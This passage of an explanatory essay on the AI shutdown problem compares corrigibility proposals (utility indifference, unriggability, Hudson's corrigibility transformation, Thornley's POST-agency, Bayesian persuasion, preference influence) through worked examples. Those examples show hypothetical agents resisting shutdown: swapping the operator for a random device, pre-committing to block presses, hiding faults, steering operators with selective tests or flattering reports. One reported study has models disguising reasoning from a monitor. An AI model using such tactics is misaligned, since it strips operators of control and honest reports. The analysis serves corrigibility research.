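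q · [mechanism blocks the button] · R_C + (1 − q) · [mechanism presses the button] · R_S

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

The agent sees whether the button goes down but not why. If it goes down, the only case that can still affect the score is the one in which the mechanism pressed it, so the agent pursues R_S. A human's press therefore stops the agent just as the mechanism's would. The agent also gains nothing by pushing the button or guarding it, because neither makes a difference in the cases that affect the score. Until the button's state is known, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions.

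But this agent behaves as though a button press had nothing to do with what the operators intend. It might bet that the button will stay up while an operator is reaching for it. A more serious problem arises when the mechanism blocks the button. Operators who press it and find that nothing happens will try to stop the agent some other way, with bombs if necessary. Their resistance would lower the agent's score on R_C, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, for instance by manipulating them psychologically beforehand.

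The causal counterfactual is uninfluenceable, the stricter of the two conditions, because the agent can't influence the die. The agent may still manipulate its operators. The first version of *The best value indifference method (so far)* misclassified the causal counterfactual, and a reader objected. The reader pointed out that an agent can influence a press without changing its probability, by building a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to press, but can't influence the random mechanism. Armstrong agreed and corrected the post to say that the causal counterfactual is both unbiased (his earlier word for unriggable) and uninfluenceable.

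The same post contrasts this repair with the evidential counterfactual, which is neither unriggable nor uninfluenceable. The designer adjusts the agent's rewards, as in utility indifference, so that the agent treats the chance of a button press as fixed, with no hidden mechanism involved. The agent can still change the real chance, and if it ties the press to a rare event, such as winning a lottery, it will act as though that event were much more likely than it is. Armstrong adds that neither approach distinguishes an agent that merely learns that humans intend to press the button from one that makes them intend to.

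*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two subagents, one of which acts as though a button press is certain and the other as though it is impossible. They bet all their influence against each other on the outcome, so whichever is right takes control. Until then, the agent may take only actions that both subagents rate at least as good as a default action. This preserves options for either outcome, and whether the real button is pressed still determines which goal the agent pursues. But each subagent plans as though it already knew what the operator will do.

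### Keeping the average fixed

Armstrong and colleagues' second method avoids false beliefs about the button. It lets the agent predict a press accurately but changes how much weight a press gives to shutting down. Whenever an action would shift the expected goal, the method adds a correction that shifts it back:

T(ha) = e′(h) − Σ P(o | ha, ξ) · e(hao)

Here e is the expected goal if the agent follows the default policy from then on, and e′ is the corrected version, which equals e at the start. The sum runs over the next observations. The agent adds T to every goal it might have after taking action *a*, which makes the corrected process unriggable.

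Suppose again that the chance of a press is 0.2 under the default policy, and that the agent can lower it to 0.05 or raise it to 0.5. If the agent raises it, the expected weight on shutdown goes up by 0.3, so T subtracts 0.3. The weight is then 0.7 after a press and −0.3 without one. If the agent lowers it, T adds 0.15, and the weights are 1.15 and 0.15. The expected weight is 0.2 in both cases, the same as under the default policy, but an agent with a weight of −0.3 on shutdown gains by doing badly at the shutdown goal.

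*The best value indifference method (so far)* deals with this by choosing new weights between 0 and 1 that minimise the average squared distance from the original weights, while keeping the average weight at 0.2.

| Action | Chance of a press | Original weights on shutdown (press / no press) | Simple shift | Closest admissible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.05 | 1 / 0 | 1.15 / 0.15 | 1 / 0.16 |
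| Leave | 0.2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Cause | 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.7 / −0.3 | 0.4 / 0 |

To see how this affects the agent's motives, suppose carrying on is worth 10 under R_C and 0 under R_S, while shutting down is worth 0 under R_C and either 4 or 12 under R_S. The agent learns whether there was a press, then takes the action that scores higher under its weighted goal. The corrected figures use the closest admissible weights.

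| Action | Shutdown worth 4, uncorrected | Shutdown worth 4, corrected | Shutdown worth 12, uncorrected | Shutdown worth 12, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Leave | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Cause | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |

The uncorrected agent interferes in both cases, while the corrected one does best by leaving the button alone. An agent that leaves the button alone ends up certain of its goal, but one that pushes it often ends up with a mixture of two goals that it can't serve at once.

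The simple shift is less reliable. When shutdown is worth 12, raising the chance of a press to 0.5 still scores 10.7 under it, compared with 10.4 for leaving the button alone. Armstrong mentions the simple shift as an alternative for designers willing to let an agent gain from pushing when it is about to learn its goal for certain.

Even with admissible weights, a press no longer guarantees that the agent shuts down. After raising the chance to 0.5, the agent gives shutdown a weight of 0.4 when the press comes, so it stops only if shutting down is worth more than one and a half times as much as carrying on. If shutdown is worth 12 and carrying on is worth 10, it compares 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 with 0.6 × 10 = 6 and carries on. An agent that has lowered the chance to 0.05 obeys any press that gets through. If none does, a weight of 0.16 on shutdown will rarely be enough to make it stop.

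The 0.4 is the same figure as under the first method, where it was the probability that the operator would have pressed anyway. The two methods agree here because the agent's push only added presses. They can differ a great deal when the agent has an accident it didn't expect. Suppose a shortcut carries a 1% risk of an accident, after which the operator is certain to press the button. Otherwise the chance of a press stays at 0.2. The shortcut raises the overall chance to

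0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

so the correction is only −0.008. If the accident happens and the operator presses, shutdown gets a weight of 0.992. Under the first method it would get 0.2, because the press tells the agent nothing about what the operator would have done without the accident.

The second method is therefore much better at handling surprises, but it is bad at handling harm that the agent foresees, because a shutdown order counts for less when the agent's plan is more likely to provoke it. If the agent knows that its plan will alarm the operator enough to raise the chance of a press to 0.9, a press gets a weight of only 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22.

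Armstrong was unsure how the method would work with a real shutdown problem. The commenter who got stuck on this had started with the obvious translation, in which a press selects the shutdown goal. Armstrong replied that the correction wouldn't change this setup for actions that don't affect the chance of a press, and would undo small effects. He didn't know what several actions with large effects would lead to: "in expectation, nothing, but in actual fact...". The commenter pointed out that the method needs two probability distributions, which Armstrong hadn't specified.

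Armstrong then supplied them, but only for humans who have already decided. The original process follows whichever command the agent sees, and the corrected one starts from the probability of each command under a default policy. The commenter asked about the notation, and the thread ends there without a worked example. Such an example would have been an easy case, because an agent that can't tamper with the command has no influence to correct.

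Armstrong also concedes that over many steps the corrections can leave the agent with a goal that differs from the one the humans now want. He thinks this will usually discourage the agent from influencing people, since it tends to do better when they agree with its goal. He argues that if it later manipulates them into agreeing, this on average only undoes its earlier manipulation. That is not very reassuring for a shutdown order, because undoing earlier manipulation could mean talking an operator out of an order they had good reason to give.

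### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a hypothetical about the agent's response to an order instead of the operator's decision to give one. It first lets the agent refuse orders without penalty, so the agent has no need to put effort into preventing them. Each action then earns the long-run score the agent predicts for that action if it refuses every order, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent also gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting. It considers only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its future.

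In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a square where it may receive a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, taking a detour to the button is worth 9, and going straight while accepting requests is worth 6. The new goal gives 10 + δ for going straight and accepting, and 9 + δ for taking the detour and accepting, so the agent goes straight and stops if told to.

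Hudson proves that this works, without reducing performance, for any goal that assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. In a test with language models, putting the idea in the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

An actual order once again means "stop". The process is still riggable, since the agent's actions can change the chance of an order, but the agent no longer gains from making one less likely. However, Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing an order when it can do so without losing anything, and advises designers to make sure the agent always loses something by disrupting the channel for orders. That is practical for an off-switch but much harder for a progress report, because leaving out a fault takes no more effort than mentioning it.

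## Interference that leaves the chance of shutdown unchanged

Unriggability and the correction that enforces it concern only the probability of a shutdown order. An agent can take the decision away from its operators without changing that probability.

### A device in place of the operator

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being faulty. Its operator can tell whether it is faulty, and presses the shutdown button if and only if it is. The agent can replace the operator's button with a device that triggers shutdown at random with a 10% chance.

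| | Operator decides | Device decides |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent stopped | 10% | 1% |
| Faulty agent left running | 0% | 9% |
| Sound agent stopped | 0% | 9% |
| Sound agent left running | 90% | 81% |
| Total chance of a press | 10% | 10% |

The operator is never wrong, so a press by the operator means that the agent is certainly faulty. The device is wrong 18% of the time, and an agent it stops is no more likely to be faulty than one it leaves running.

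Whether this process is unriggable depends on when the agent can make the swap, because Armstrong and colleagues' condition has to hold from every history, not just at the start. If the agent has to choose before it knows whether it is faulty, the process is unriggable, because the chance of a press is 0.1 whichever it chooses and none of its later choices matter.

If the agent can still make the swap after learning that it is faulty, the process is riggable. Once the agent knows about the fault, the chance of a press is 1 if it leaves the operator in charge and 0.1 if it connects the device. An agent that plans to make the swap only if it finds a fault cuts its overall chance of shutdown to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Even an early clue about its own state would have some of this effect, as the mother's diary did for the child.

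The process is influenceable in both cases. An environment settles whether the agent is faulty and whether the device would press if the agent connected it, which gives four possibilities:

| Environment | Probability | Operator's verdict | Device's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, device would press | 0.01 | stop | stop |
| Faulty, device would not press | 0.09 | stop | carry on |
| Sound, device would press | 0.09 | carry on | stop |
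| Sound, device would not press | 0.81 | carry on | carry on |

This is the parents example with the operator as the mother and the device as the father. Where they disagree, the agent's choice determines the verdict, so no rule η can assign a verdict to the environment. The early swap is unriggable only because the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

Theorem 4 still provides an uninfluenceable substitute, with a yes world in which the button is pressed whether the operator or the device is in charge. But in that world, an agent that leaves the operator in charge is certain to be faulty, while one that connects the device has a 10% chance of being faulty, so rewiring the button would change whether the agent was already faulty before the rewiring.

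### What the agent gains

The agent needs a reason to make the swap, since its chance of being stopped stays the same. Suppose the fault is an accounting bug that triples its score, so that carrying on is worth 30 to a faulty agent and 10 to a sound one. Shutting down is worth 4 to either. Before it knows which it is, the agent compares

Operator: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
Device: 0.1 × 4 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.2

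and connects the device. The gain of 1.8 comes from moving 9% of the presses from cases where a press costs the agent 26 to cases where it costs 6. If the fault lowered the agent's score instead, it would do better to leave the operator in charge. So the agent gains by removing the operator's control over the faults that make it look successful, which are also the ones its results are least likely to reveal.

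Armstrong and colleagues' correction doesn't help with the early swap, which leaves the expected verdict unchanged, so the correction is zero. It does work against the late swap. An agent that already knows it is faulty has an expected weight of 1 on shutdown. Admissible weights can average 1 only if shutdown gets a weight of 1 whether or not the device presses, so the agent shuts down either way. A corrected agent that wants to keep a profitable fault therefore has to act before it finds out whether it has one.

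### Coins and lottery tickets

The coin-flipping robot from the discussion under *The best value indifference method (so far)* is a simpler version of this device. A fair coin preserves the chance of a press only if the operator would have pressed half the time, but the agent could weight the coin to match any other chance.

Armstrong called such a swap "unbiased influence", meaning that one random event is replaced with another that has the same mean. The mean of a yes-or-no event is its probability, so two events can have the same mean but happen in different circumstances.

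The lottery problem affects the evidential counterfactual, under which the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed. Suppose that chance is one in five. The agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges for the button to be pressed if and only if the ticket wins. It then behaves as though the ticket had a one-in-five chance of winning.

Armstrong's corrected method removes this mistake by changing the weight on shutdown instead. Shutdown gets a weight of 1 if the ticket wins and almost exactly 0.2 if it loses, which keeps the average at 0.2. In Armstrong's words, the agent has "simply split this expectation differently" across the worlds where it wins and loses.

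The corrected version is hardly better for the operator. The button stays up 999,999 times in a million, no matter how good the operator's reason for pressing it, and a weight of 0.2 will seldom make the agent stop. The agent could also avoid the correction by choosing a lottery in which one ticket in five wins. The chance of a press would still be 0.2, but whether the button was pressed would depend entirely on the draw.

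### Presses moved from one world to another

An agent can have an incentive to use the same trick even if it doesn't want to change its chance of being stopped. Alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how this can happen in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, which grew out of a discussion with Sami Petersen about agents with incomplete preferences.

An ordinary agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. Wentworth argues that such an agent can't, in general, put effort into getting good runs instead of poor ones but none into causing or preventing a press. If it considered a shutdown exactly as good as a poor run and exactly as good as a good run, it would have to consider the two runs equally good. The agent therefore needs a gap in its preferences, so that it neither ranks a shutdown against a run nor considers them equal.

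But an agent with such a gap can make two commitments in advance. It can arrange for a press in some cases that would otherwise have ended in a poor run, and block the press in some that would otherwise have ended in shutdown, so as to get a good run instead. A reader of the post put numbers on this:

| | Good run | Poor run | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the commitments | 10% | 40% | 50% |
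| With the commitments | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The chance of shutdown is still 50%, so the agent hasn't traded running for stopping or the reverse. But far more of the cases where it keeps running now go well, which it counts as an improvement. To achieve this, it has overridden the operators in 60% of cases, half of them by pressing the shutdown button and half by blocking it. Petersen calls this "trammelling".

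An agent in this position might well be able to change the total chance of shutdown, which would make the process riggable, but it leaves that chance unchanged because of its preferences. Wentworth's argument is therefore a problem for designers who try to remove the agent's preference between running and stopping, as well as for those who try to keep that chance fixed.

One commenter asked why trammelling is so bad if the button is just as likely to go down as before. The reply was that people want a button so that they can choose whether to press it. Pressing it when they don't want it pressed is bad, and so is blocking it when they do, and neither becomes less bad if both happen equally often.

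This reply seems right, and the faulty agent shows why. Suppose a faulty agent does 100 units of damage if nobody stops it, and stopping a sound agent wastes 1 unit of work. The device then costs its operators

0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 1 = 9.09

on average. The presses cancel in the total, but the damage from wrongful blocking and the waste from wrongful pressing add up.

Wentworth suspects that the solution has to involve causation. On this view, the agent shouldn't cause any switches between pressed and unpressed outcomes, even if the frequency of each outcome stays the same.

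### Thornley's answer

Commenting on the post, Thornley argued that his own proposal avoids the problem. He wants to train agents that have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time, and that never pay a cost to make one shutdown time more likely than another. (In gridworld tests that Thorstad describes, agents trained along these lines learned to choose between longer and shorter runs with nearly equal probability.)

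Thornley's argument relies on the fact that blocking a shutdown button takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its work. Whenever the shutdown comes, an agent that resisted will have done slightly worse than it could have, so it already prefers not to resist. Trammelling can't reverse that preference, though it can create one where the agent had none.

He added that trammelling could only do harm here if the agent first treated some shutdown times as impossible and later treated them as possible. An agent that updates by Bayes's rule can't do that, because no evidence can raise a zero probability above zero.

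The reader who supplied the numbers wasn't convinced that resisting always has a downside for the agent. An agent may have idle moments with nothing better to do. If the button needs maintenance, the agent can save effort by letting it fail. Lying to the operators may take less effort than collecting true data for them. The reader also doubted that training could produce a gap that holds exactly. Someone who can't rank two prizes, and has an even chance of getting either, would surely give up a dollar from one to add a billion dollars to the other. An agent might likewise accept a tiny loss in the worlds where it shuts down for a large gain in the worlds where it doesn't.

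Thornley (2025) concedes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that his agents have a related incentive. Soares and colleagues had called it "managing the news", which means committing in advance to resist shutdown if things turn out well, or to seek it if they turn out badly. In Thornley's example, an agent earns $2 over two steps, and a coin toss decides what it could earn at the third. If the toss goes badly, the agent will keep running and earn nothing more. If it goes well, the agent could earn another $3, but the operators will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist this shutdown.

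| | Stopped before the third step | Runs, earns nothing more | Runs, earns $3 more | Average total if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

If the operators stop the agent before the third step, it has $2 with or without the robot. The agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is and considers only how well it does given each one. The robot makes no difference given an early shutdown and helps given a later one, so the agent builds it. Here the chance of an early shutdown does fall, from 0.4 to 0.1, which unriggability would rule out. But as in Wentworth's case, the agent gains because good results make up a larger share of the worlds in which it keeps running, not because early shutdown is less likely.

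Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, since afterwards even a small cost is normally enough to stop it from resisting. Committing also has a cost, and in this example the agent won't build the robot if doing so costs more than about 42 cents at the first step. Thornley adds that the cheapest way to commit will probably be obvious, so operators can notice it and shut the agent down. If the cheapest way is hidden, he expects the agent mainly to commit to shutting itself down immediately on all but the very best news.

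These are good reasons not to worry much about robots that guard buttons. They are less reassuring about software, where a commitment can be a single line in a settings file. For example, an agent that sets up its own error alerts also decides in advance which faults its operators will hear about, and a bad choice may be no harder for it to make than a good one. An agent that shuts itself down in response to ordinary news is fairly harmless, but it too has made a decision that belonged to its operators.

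### Why the operator presses

For a device that presses at random, the damage to the operator's control has a simple formula. Let f be the chance of a fault, and let the operator press with probability a if the agent is faulty and b if it is sound. Replacing the operator with a random device that presses equally often leaves an extra

f · (1 − f) · (a − b)

of cases with a faulty agent running, and needlessly stops a sound agent in exactly as many. With f = 0.1, a = 1 and b = 0, this gives the 9% in the first table. An operator who catches 90% of faults and stops 5% of sound agents by mistake would lose 7.65%. If a and b are equal, the loss is zero, because the operator's presses had nothing to do with faults to begin with.

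The total chance of a press doesn't distinguish a from b, so a condition stronger than unriggability has to depend on *when* the presses come. But keeping the presses matched to a known fault isn't enough. Suppose the agent replaces the operator with a perfect detector for the accounting bug. If the agent's prior rules out the operator pressing for any other reason, the operator and the detector agree in every environment the agent thinks possible, so the process counts as uninfluenceable. If the agent then deletes the backups, the detector does nothing, though an operator who still had the button would press it.

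A condition that protects the operator's decision therefore has to ensure that the button is pressed if and only if the operator sees reason to stop the agent, even if nobody foresaw that reason when the agent started.

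## Honest warnings, good conduct and selective evidence

An agent can take over its operators' decision without changing the chance of a shutdown order, or change that chance a great deal without taking anything away from them.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent discovers that it has been counting some invoices twice, and its operators haven't noticed. It expects them to shut it down with probability 0.05 if it says nothing and 0.8 if it tells them. The two options lead to different expected verdicts, so the process is riggable.

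The correction that Armstrong and colleagues use to keep the average weight on shutdown fixed gives different results depending on the default policy. If the default is to say nothing, the honest report counts as influence, because it raises the chance of a shutdown order from 0.05 to 0.8. With weights between 0 and 1, an order that follows the report gets a weight of only 0.05 / 0.8, or about 0.06, so the agent admits the fault and then has almost no reason to obey. If the default is to report faults, the order gets full weight. An agent that keeps quiet then gives shutdown a weight of (0.8 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.79, even if nobody presses the button. So the correction works well if the default policy includes honest reporting, but then the designer has to decide in advance what the agent should disclose.

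Good work, by contrast, lowers the chance of a press. Suppose the operators press the button in 90% of cases where the accounts are wrong and 5% of cases where they are right. The chance of a press is then 30.5% for a careless agent that gets the accounts wrong 30% of the time, and 6.7% for a careful one that gets them wrong 2% of the time. If the careful agent had to keep the chance at 30.5%, it would have to provoke many presses that had nothing to do with its accounts.

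A reader raised this problem in the comments on Thornley's paper. The reader argued that a competent agent will always lower the chance that the button is pressed, ideally to zero, because people who are happy with an agent don't want to stop it. An agent that had to keep this chance constant might do good work in secret while stirring up fears about AI. It might even kill everyone and put a random number generator in charge of the button, since human reactions disturb the probability most. The reader thought that designers should instead protect the causal link between bad outcomes and a press. If an agent has hidden the button and sees that everybody is unhappy, it should press the button itself with certainty, not with whatever probability a press had before.

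Thornley agreed that the chance of shutdown shouldn't stay constant in all situations. His First Theorem is about shutdown-influencing states, where the agent can affect only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. In those states he wants the agent to have no preference between its actions, because an agent with a preference would resist shutdown.

This answer works well for careful bookkeeping, because careful bookkeeping changes much more than the chance of a press. But it also leaves out most honest warnings. Operators who read a warning and let the agent continue will probably correct the accounts and watch the agent more closely, so the warning changes what happens even if nobody presses the button. If a warning did affect only the chance of a press, an agent with no preference would have no reason to hide the fault or to mention it.

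The reader went further and argued that if the button should go down exactly when the AI is untrustworthy, anyone who can check that this link is intact already has a definition of a trustworthy AI and could build one without a button. That doesn't follow, because operators can recognise a doubled invoice as a reason to stop an agent without being able to define trustworthiness in general.

### Why a fixed fact cannot replace the verdict

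Uninfluenceability rules out operators who would stop an agent for falsifying the accounts but otherwise let it carry on. The rule η can assign only one verdict, or one set of probabilities, to such an environment, so it must be wrong either for an agent that falsifies the accounts or for one that doesn't. Learning more about the operators won't help, because the agent may already know exactly how they would respond. The contradiction here comes from one consistent group of people who care what the agent does, whereas in the parents example it came from two people who disagreed.

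The operators' way of responding stays fixed. A designer could try to write it into the goal, but the agent would behave exactly as before. A single reward function can give every history the same score as the button does. A process that always returns that function is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has the same reason to hide falsified accounts.

The designer could instead base the score on what the agent did, so that hiding it would not change the score. But such a score would miss any fault nobody had foreseen, as would the perfect detector for the accounting bug.

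Another option is to rely on what the operators would say at a set time, but people's answers may not be stable enough. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

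An operator's answers may be no steadier when a shutdown decision is close, and an agent could exploit this by asking again, even if it words every question fairly. Suppose the operator would say "stop" four times out of five, with each answer independent of the others. If the agent may ask up to three times and acts on the first "carry on", the chance that it stops falls from 0.8 to 0.8³, or about 0.51.

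### Allowing the agent to cause a shutdown

A rule can permit honest warnings by banning only the prevention of shutdown, as Thorstad's does. Thorstad's rule covers shutdown requests in any form, not just button presses. It applies only in specified circumstances, mainly when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent.

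This rule would let the bookkeeping agent report its fault. It also leaves more room for good conduct, because an agent may make a shutdown request less likely by working well, unless it is about to cause a catastrophe. In that case it shouldn't be reassuring its operators, however good the rest of its work is.

The rule doesn't require the agent to give a warning, though. Silence counts as preventing a request only if the agent was already expected to speak. The rule also allows the case that worried Soares and colleagues, in which an agent that wants to be shut down does harm to get the button pressed. A designer who drops the ban on causing requests therefore needs some other rule against causing them by doing harm. And because Thorstad's version covers only catastrophes, it doesn't apply when a company wants to stop an agent for making ordinary mistakes.

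Thorstad also thinks that some proposed solutions reduce performance too much, such as Thornley's suggestion of training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small gridworld, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however many extra coins the long run offers. Thorstad argues that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. The missed coins are a real loss in performance, but nobody in the gridworld is deciding whether to stop the agent. When operators are making that decision, an agent that gives itself more time is taking the decision from them.

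### Truthful evidence that steers

An agent can also influence a shutdown decision by choosing which evidence its operators will see, even if it never lies and they reason well. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose how to investigate but must report the full result.

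Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The result then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. In half of those cases the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

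The same method works on a shutdown decision. Suppose an operator thinks an agent is 60% likely to be faulty, and will press the shutdown button only if that probability is above 50%. The agent, which doesn't know whether it is faulty, chooses a test that returns "fine" for every sound agent and for two thirds of faulty ones. The operator sees "fine" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. The agent is faulty in half of those cases, so the operator's belief falls to exactly 50% and the operator doesn't press. In the other 20% of cases, the operator is certain of a fault and presses.

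| | No test | Fully accurate test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Faulty agent left running | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Sound agent stopped | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Operator's average belief in a fault | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The operator's average belief under the selective test is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The agent can't expect to move this belief in either direction, but it can cut the chance that the operator presses the button from 100% to 20%. So an agent may be able to rig the operator's decision even when the operator's beliefs are unriggable.

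This is possible because the operator's decision changes abruptly at 50%. The agent can lower the operator's belief to the threshold in most cases and balance this by raising it to certainty in a few. This would fail if the operator pressed with a probability equal to that belief, because the chance of a press would then be 60% under any test. But with no test, this operator would make the wrong decision 48% of the time, compared with 40% for one who always pressed.

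The fixed average still limits what the agent can achieve. If the operator starts with belief p and presses above a threshold t, and p is higher than t, no choice of evidence can bring the chance of a press below

(p − t) / (1 − t)

In the example this is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the selective test is the best the agent can do. If the operator pressed whenever a fault was more than 10% likely, the minimum would be about 56%, close to the 60% under the fully accurate test. An operator who acts on slight suspicion is therefore hard to steer in this way. If p is below t, the agent doesn't need a test, because an operator who hears nothing won't press.

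Applying unriggability to the press itself would rule out the selective test, but also the fully accurate one, which lowers the chance of a press from 100% to 60%. It would allow only tests that never change the operator's decision. A ban on making shutdown less likely overall would also rule out the accurate test. Thorstad's idea of limiting the ban to certain circumstances works better here. If the ban applies only when the agent is faulty, it permits the accurate test, under which the operator still stops every faulty agent, and forbids the selective test, under which the operator stops only a third of them. But the designer must be able to say which faults count.

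The selective test does not help the operator, who makes the right decision 60% of the time with or without it. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a version with several yes-or-no facts. The AI knows all of them and wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the human wants to guess correctly. Even if the AI picks whichever of its best strategies helps the human most, the human's expected number of correct guesses is at most one and a half times what it would be without the AI. If the facts are independent, the human gains nothing. If they are related, the human can gain, by about 26% in one example with six facts.

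All of this assumes that the sender can't hide or distort a result after seeing it. Operators could enforce this for an agent by receiving its test results directly, but they would also need to stop the agent from choosing the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* already assumes a vigilant receiver who knows how the sender chose the evidence. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the same theory to benchmark how well language models persuade, and points out that the best strategy is often partial transparency.

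### Influence on what people want

So far, the operator's beliefs have changed but their aims have stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, deals with AI systems that can change the aims as well. In its model, a person has a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. An AI influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be if the AI did nothing.

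This test is much stricter than unriggability because it compares whole distributions, not just averages. It would detect the selective test, but it would also count as influence any honest warning that changed an operator's beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such an AI. One maximises the person's reward at each moment, subject to a ban on influence. In most of their examples, this allows the AI only to do nothing. Other objectives rely on the person's judgement at a particular time. Using the initial judgement can lock in an early mistake, such as an operator's approval of an agent before its faults were known. Using the final judgement gives the AI a reason to change the person so that they end up satisfied, which for a shutdown decision could mean persuading the operator not to shut it down.

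They also argue that the mathematics alone may not show whether influence is acceptable. In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings at each moment will always expose him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Most people would object to this, but the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Likewise, a true warning and a false alarm could each raise the chance of a shutdown order from 0.05 to 0.8, so a condition based only on those probabilities can't distinguish them.

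Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. The paper therefore proposes allowing a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. If several policies pass, the AI must not choose one when another passing policy would be rated higher in some states and lower in none. An honest warning could pass this test, but it is forbidden if there is even one reachable state in which the operator would rather not know. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

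Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that this is too conservative. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to limit it. One of their limits caps how far a person's expected preferences under the AI may differ from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time. For an educational system, the baseline could be a human tutor rather than inaction. Another limit, which they call epistemic integrity, forbids AI actions that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences.

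The selective test would satisfy that second limit. The Brier score, one of the measures they suggest, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). The operator's expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before the test and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 after it, so the operator's beliefs become more accurate on average even though 40% of the agents are now faulty and still running. A cap on expected preferences could also miss the manipulation, because the cap depends only on averages.

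The cap on change at each step creates a problem for urgent warnings. An operator who learns of a serious fault should quickly switch from wanting the agent to continue to wanting it stopped. If the baseline agent says nothing, a warning that changes the operator's mind this quickly may exceed the cap. A baseline agent that promptly reports faults would avoid this problem, but the designer would then have to specify which faults it reports and how.

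## Definitions based on the agent's motive or the human's judgement

Holtman describes an agent that can't change its goal but gains by drugging its teacher into smiling. This agent satisfies both of Armstrong's conditions. Holtman tentatively suggests modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, so that a designer can ask whether the agent gains by changing that state of mind.

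Operators with a shutdown button are in a similar position to the teacher. Even an agent with a fixed goal may do better if its operators are too content to stop it. Other researchers have therefore tried to define non-interference by the agent's reasons for influencing people, or by whether those people still make good decisions.

### Influence as a means to an end

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent's reasons using a diagram of its situation. Arrows show what affects what, leading from the agent's decision, through the things that decision influences, to the agent's score. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something, such as the press of a shutdown button, if it can affect its score by affecting that thing.

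To test for this, take the agent's best policy and work out its expected score. Then work it out again with one change: the press now happens as it would have after some other decision, d, while everything else still follows from the best policy. There is an incentive if

E[score, with the press as it would be under d] ≠ E[score]

Suppose the operator has a 0.3 chance of pressing the shutdown button after a plain progress report and a 0.1 chance after a flattering one. Continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. The agent does best by sending the flattering report, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If the operator responded to the flattering report as they would to the plain one, the expected value would be only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Because these values differ, the agent has an incentive to control whether the operator presses the button.

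Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. There can be no incentive, whatever the numbers are, unless the arrows lead from the decision to the press and on to the score. If they do, some choice of numbers produces an incentive, but the diagram can't show how strong it is.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change its users' opinions, because emotional users may click more predictably. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original tastes. The system then gains nothing by changing its users, provided the model doesn't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

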